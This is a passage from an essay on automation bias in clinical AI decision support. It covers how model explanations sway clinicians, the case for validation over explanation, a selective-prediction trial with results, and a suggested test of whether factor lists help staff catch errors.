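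In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not make people abandon correct assessments more often, but it seemed to make the consequences worse, as performance fell when people relied more on the system. An operator in a hurry is also likely to skip the first and fourth steps of the procedure, which take the most time and are the only ones that could have revealed the swollen calf.

Plausible explanations can make wrong advice more convincing. Umerenkov and colleagues, as described in *AI Consilium* (2026), found that a language model's explanations increased physicians' agreement with its diagnoses even though the explanations contained a nontrivial number of errors. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* concludes from earlier experiments that almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell right advice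 from wrong. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* suggests that good explanations may partly make up for the trust that an unreliable system loses. Clinicians are safer, however, if they continue to distrust such a system.

The explanation also comes from the same model and inputs as the recommendation, so it isn't independent evidence that the recommendation is right. If the software mistakes a scar for pneumonia, its heat map will mark the scar, and the clinician who looks there will see the shadow she was led to expect. To check the diagnosis, she needs other evidence, such as an old X-ray or today's blood test. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* cites research in which automation bias grew as advice became harder to verify. This is a good reason to link every listed factor to the original document or test result, with its date.

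### Validation or explanation?

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in 2021 that current explanation methods can't reassure a clinician about an individual decision. In their view, people who look at a heat map tend to assume the model found what they would have looked for. They accepted that explanations could help developers and auditors examine a model, but to decide whether it is safe to use on patients, they preferred rigorous validation, including tests on patients from other places.

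The X-ray studies support them. Testing in Indiana revealed a weakness that a clinician couldn't have found on a heat map, and in the 2023 trial, clinicians followed biased predictions even when the evidence of bias was in front of them. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* similarly recommends verifying systems over explaining them.

The asthma case is the best reply. A model that treats asthma as protective will pass a validation test at any hospital that sends asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, because these patients do die less often at such a hospital. Zech and colleagues likewise note that shortcuts based on common medical practice may work well at many hospitals and still be of little clinical use. Researchers noticed the asthma pattern because they could read it. A trial that let the model decide whom to send home might also have revealed the danger, but only by exposing patients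 to it. However, this reply supports readable models and checks by developers more than a heat map at the bedside.

Validation also can't show that one patient's blood test is five weeks old. A model that is right for 94% of patients can be wrong about this man because someone gave it the wrong data, and a list that names the white cell count lets the clinician check whether the count is current. Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, note that an explanation may persuade people without giving much evidence that a prediction is dependable, but a clinician can still check the facts it lists.

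Ghassemi and her coauthors are right that validation should take priority over explanation. A hospital shouldn't use a poorly validated model just because it comes with good explanations, and a clinician shouldn't treat a sensible list of factors as evidence that the model works. Once a model has passed validation, the list is still useful for catching errors specific to one file.

### Designs that reduce the harm

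The clearest measured improvement comes from hiding doubtful predictions. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for patients with respiratory failure. Some saw every prediction, including wrong ones. For others, the software withheld the wrong predictions and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician. The results for the conditions with doubtful predictions were:

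| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated when they shouldn't have (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat when they should have (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated almost all of the extra unnecessary treatment but none of the extra missed treatment. Clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the disease, even though they had to tick a box confirming that it didn't mean this. Those who had used decision-support software before had a false negative rate only 2 points above their baseline, compared with 13 points for the others. The researchers caution that the experienced group also contained more physicians and older people.

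Real software would probably do worse than this because it would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong. The researchers already knew the diagnoses and used them to decide which predictions to hide, so that only about 11% of the hidden predictions were correct. Hiding an error is also different from helping someone detect it.

The order in which people see the advice may matter less than the first step of the procedure implies. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 randomized trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis over conventional resources, whether it gave the first opinion or the second. That result concerns overall diagnostic performance. Even if a clinician's written first view doesn't change the diagnosis, it lets the hospital count how often wrong advice replaced a correct judgment.

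None of these trials tested the five steps together, so an organization that adopts them should measure whether they work. It could give its clinicians or underwriters 50 practice files, ten of them with a wrong recommendation, and show the key factors to a random half of the staff. If both halves catch about the same number of errors, the list isn't helping staff detect them, even if they like having it. The files should include mistakes in facts that the list omits, such as the second payslip, because a test with errors only in the listed facts would make the list look more useful than it is.
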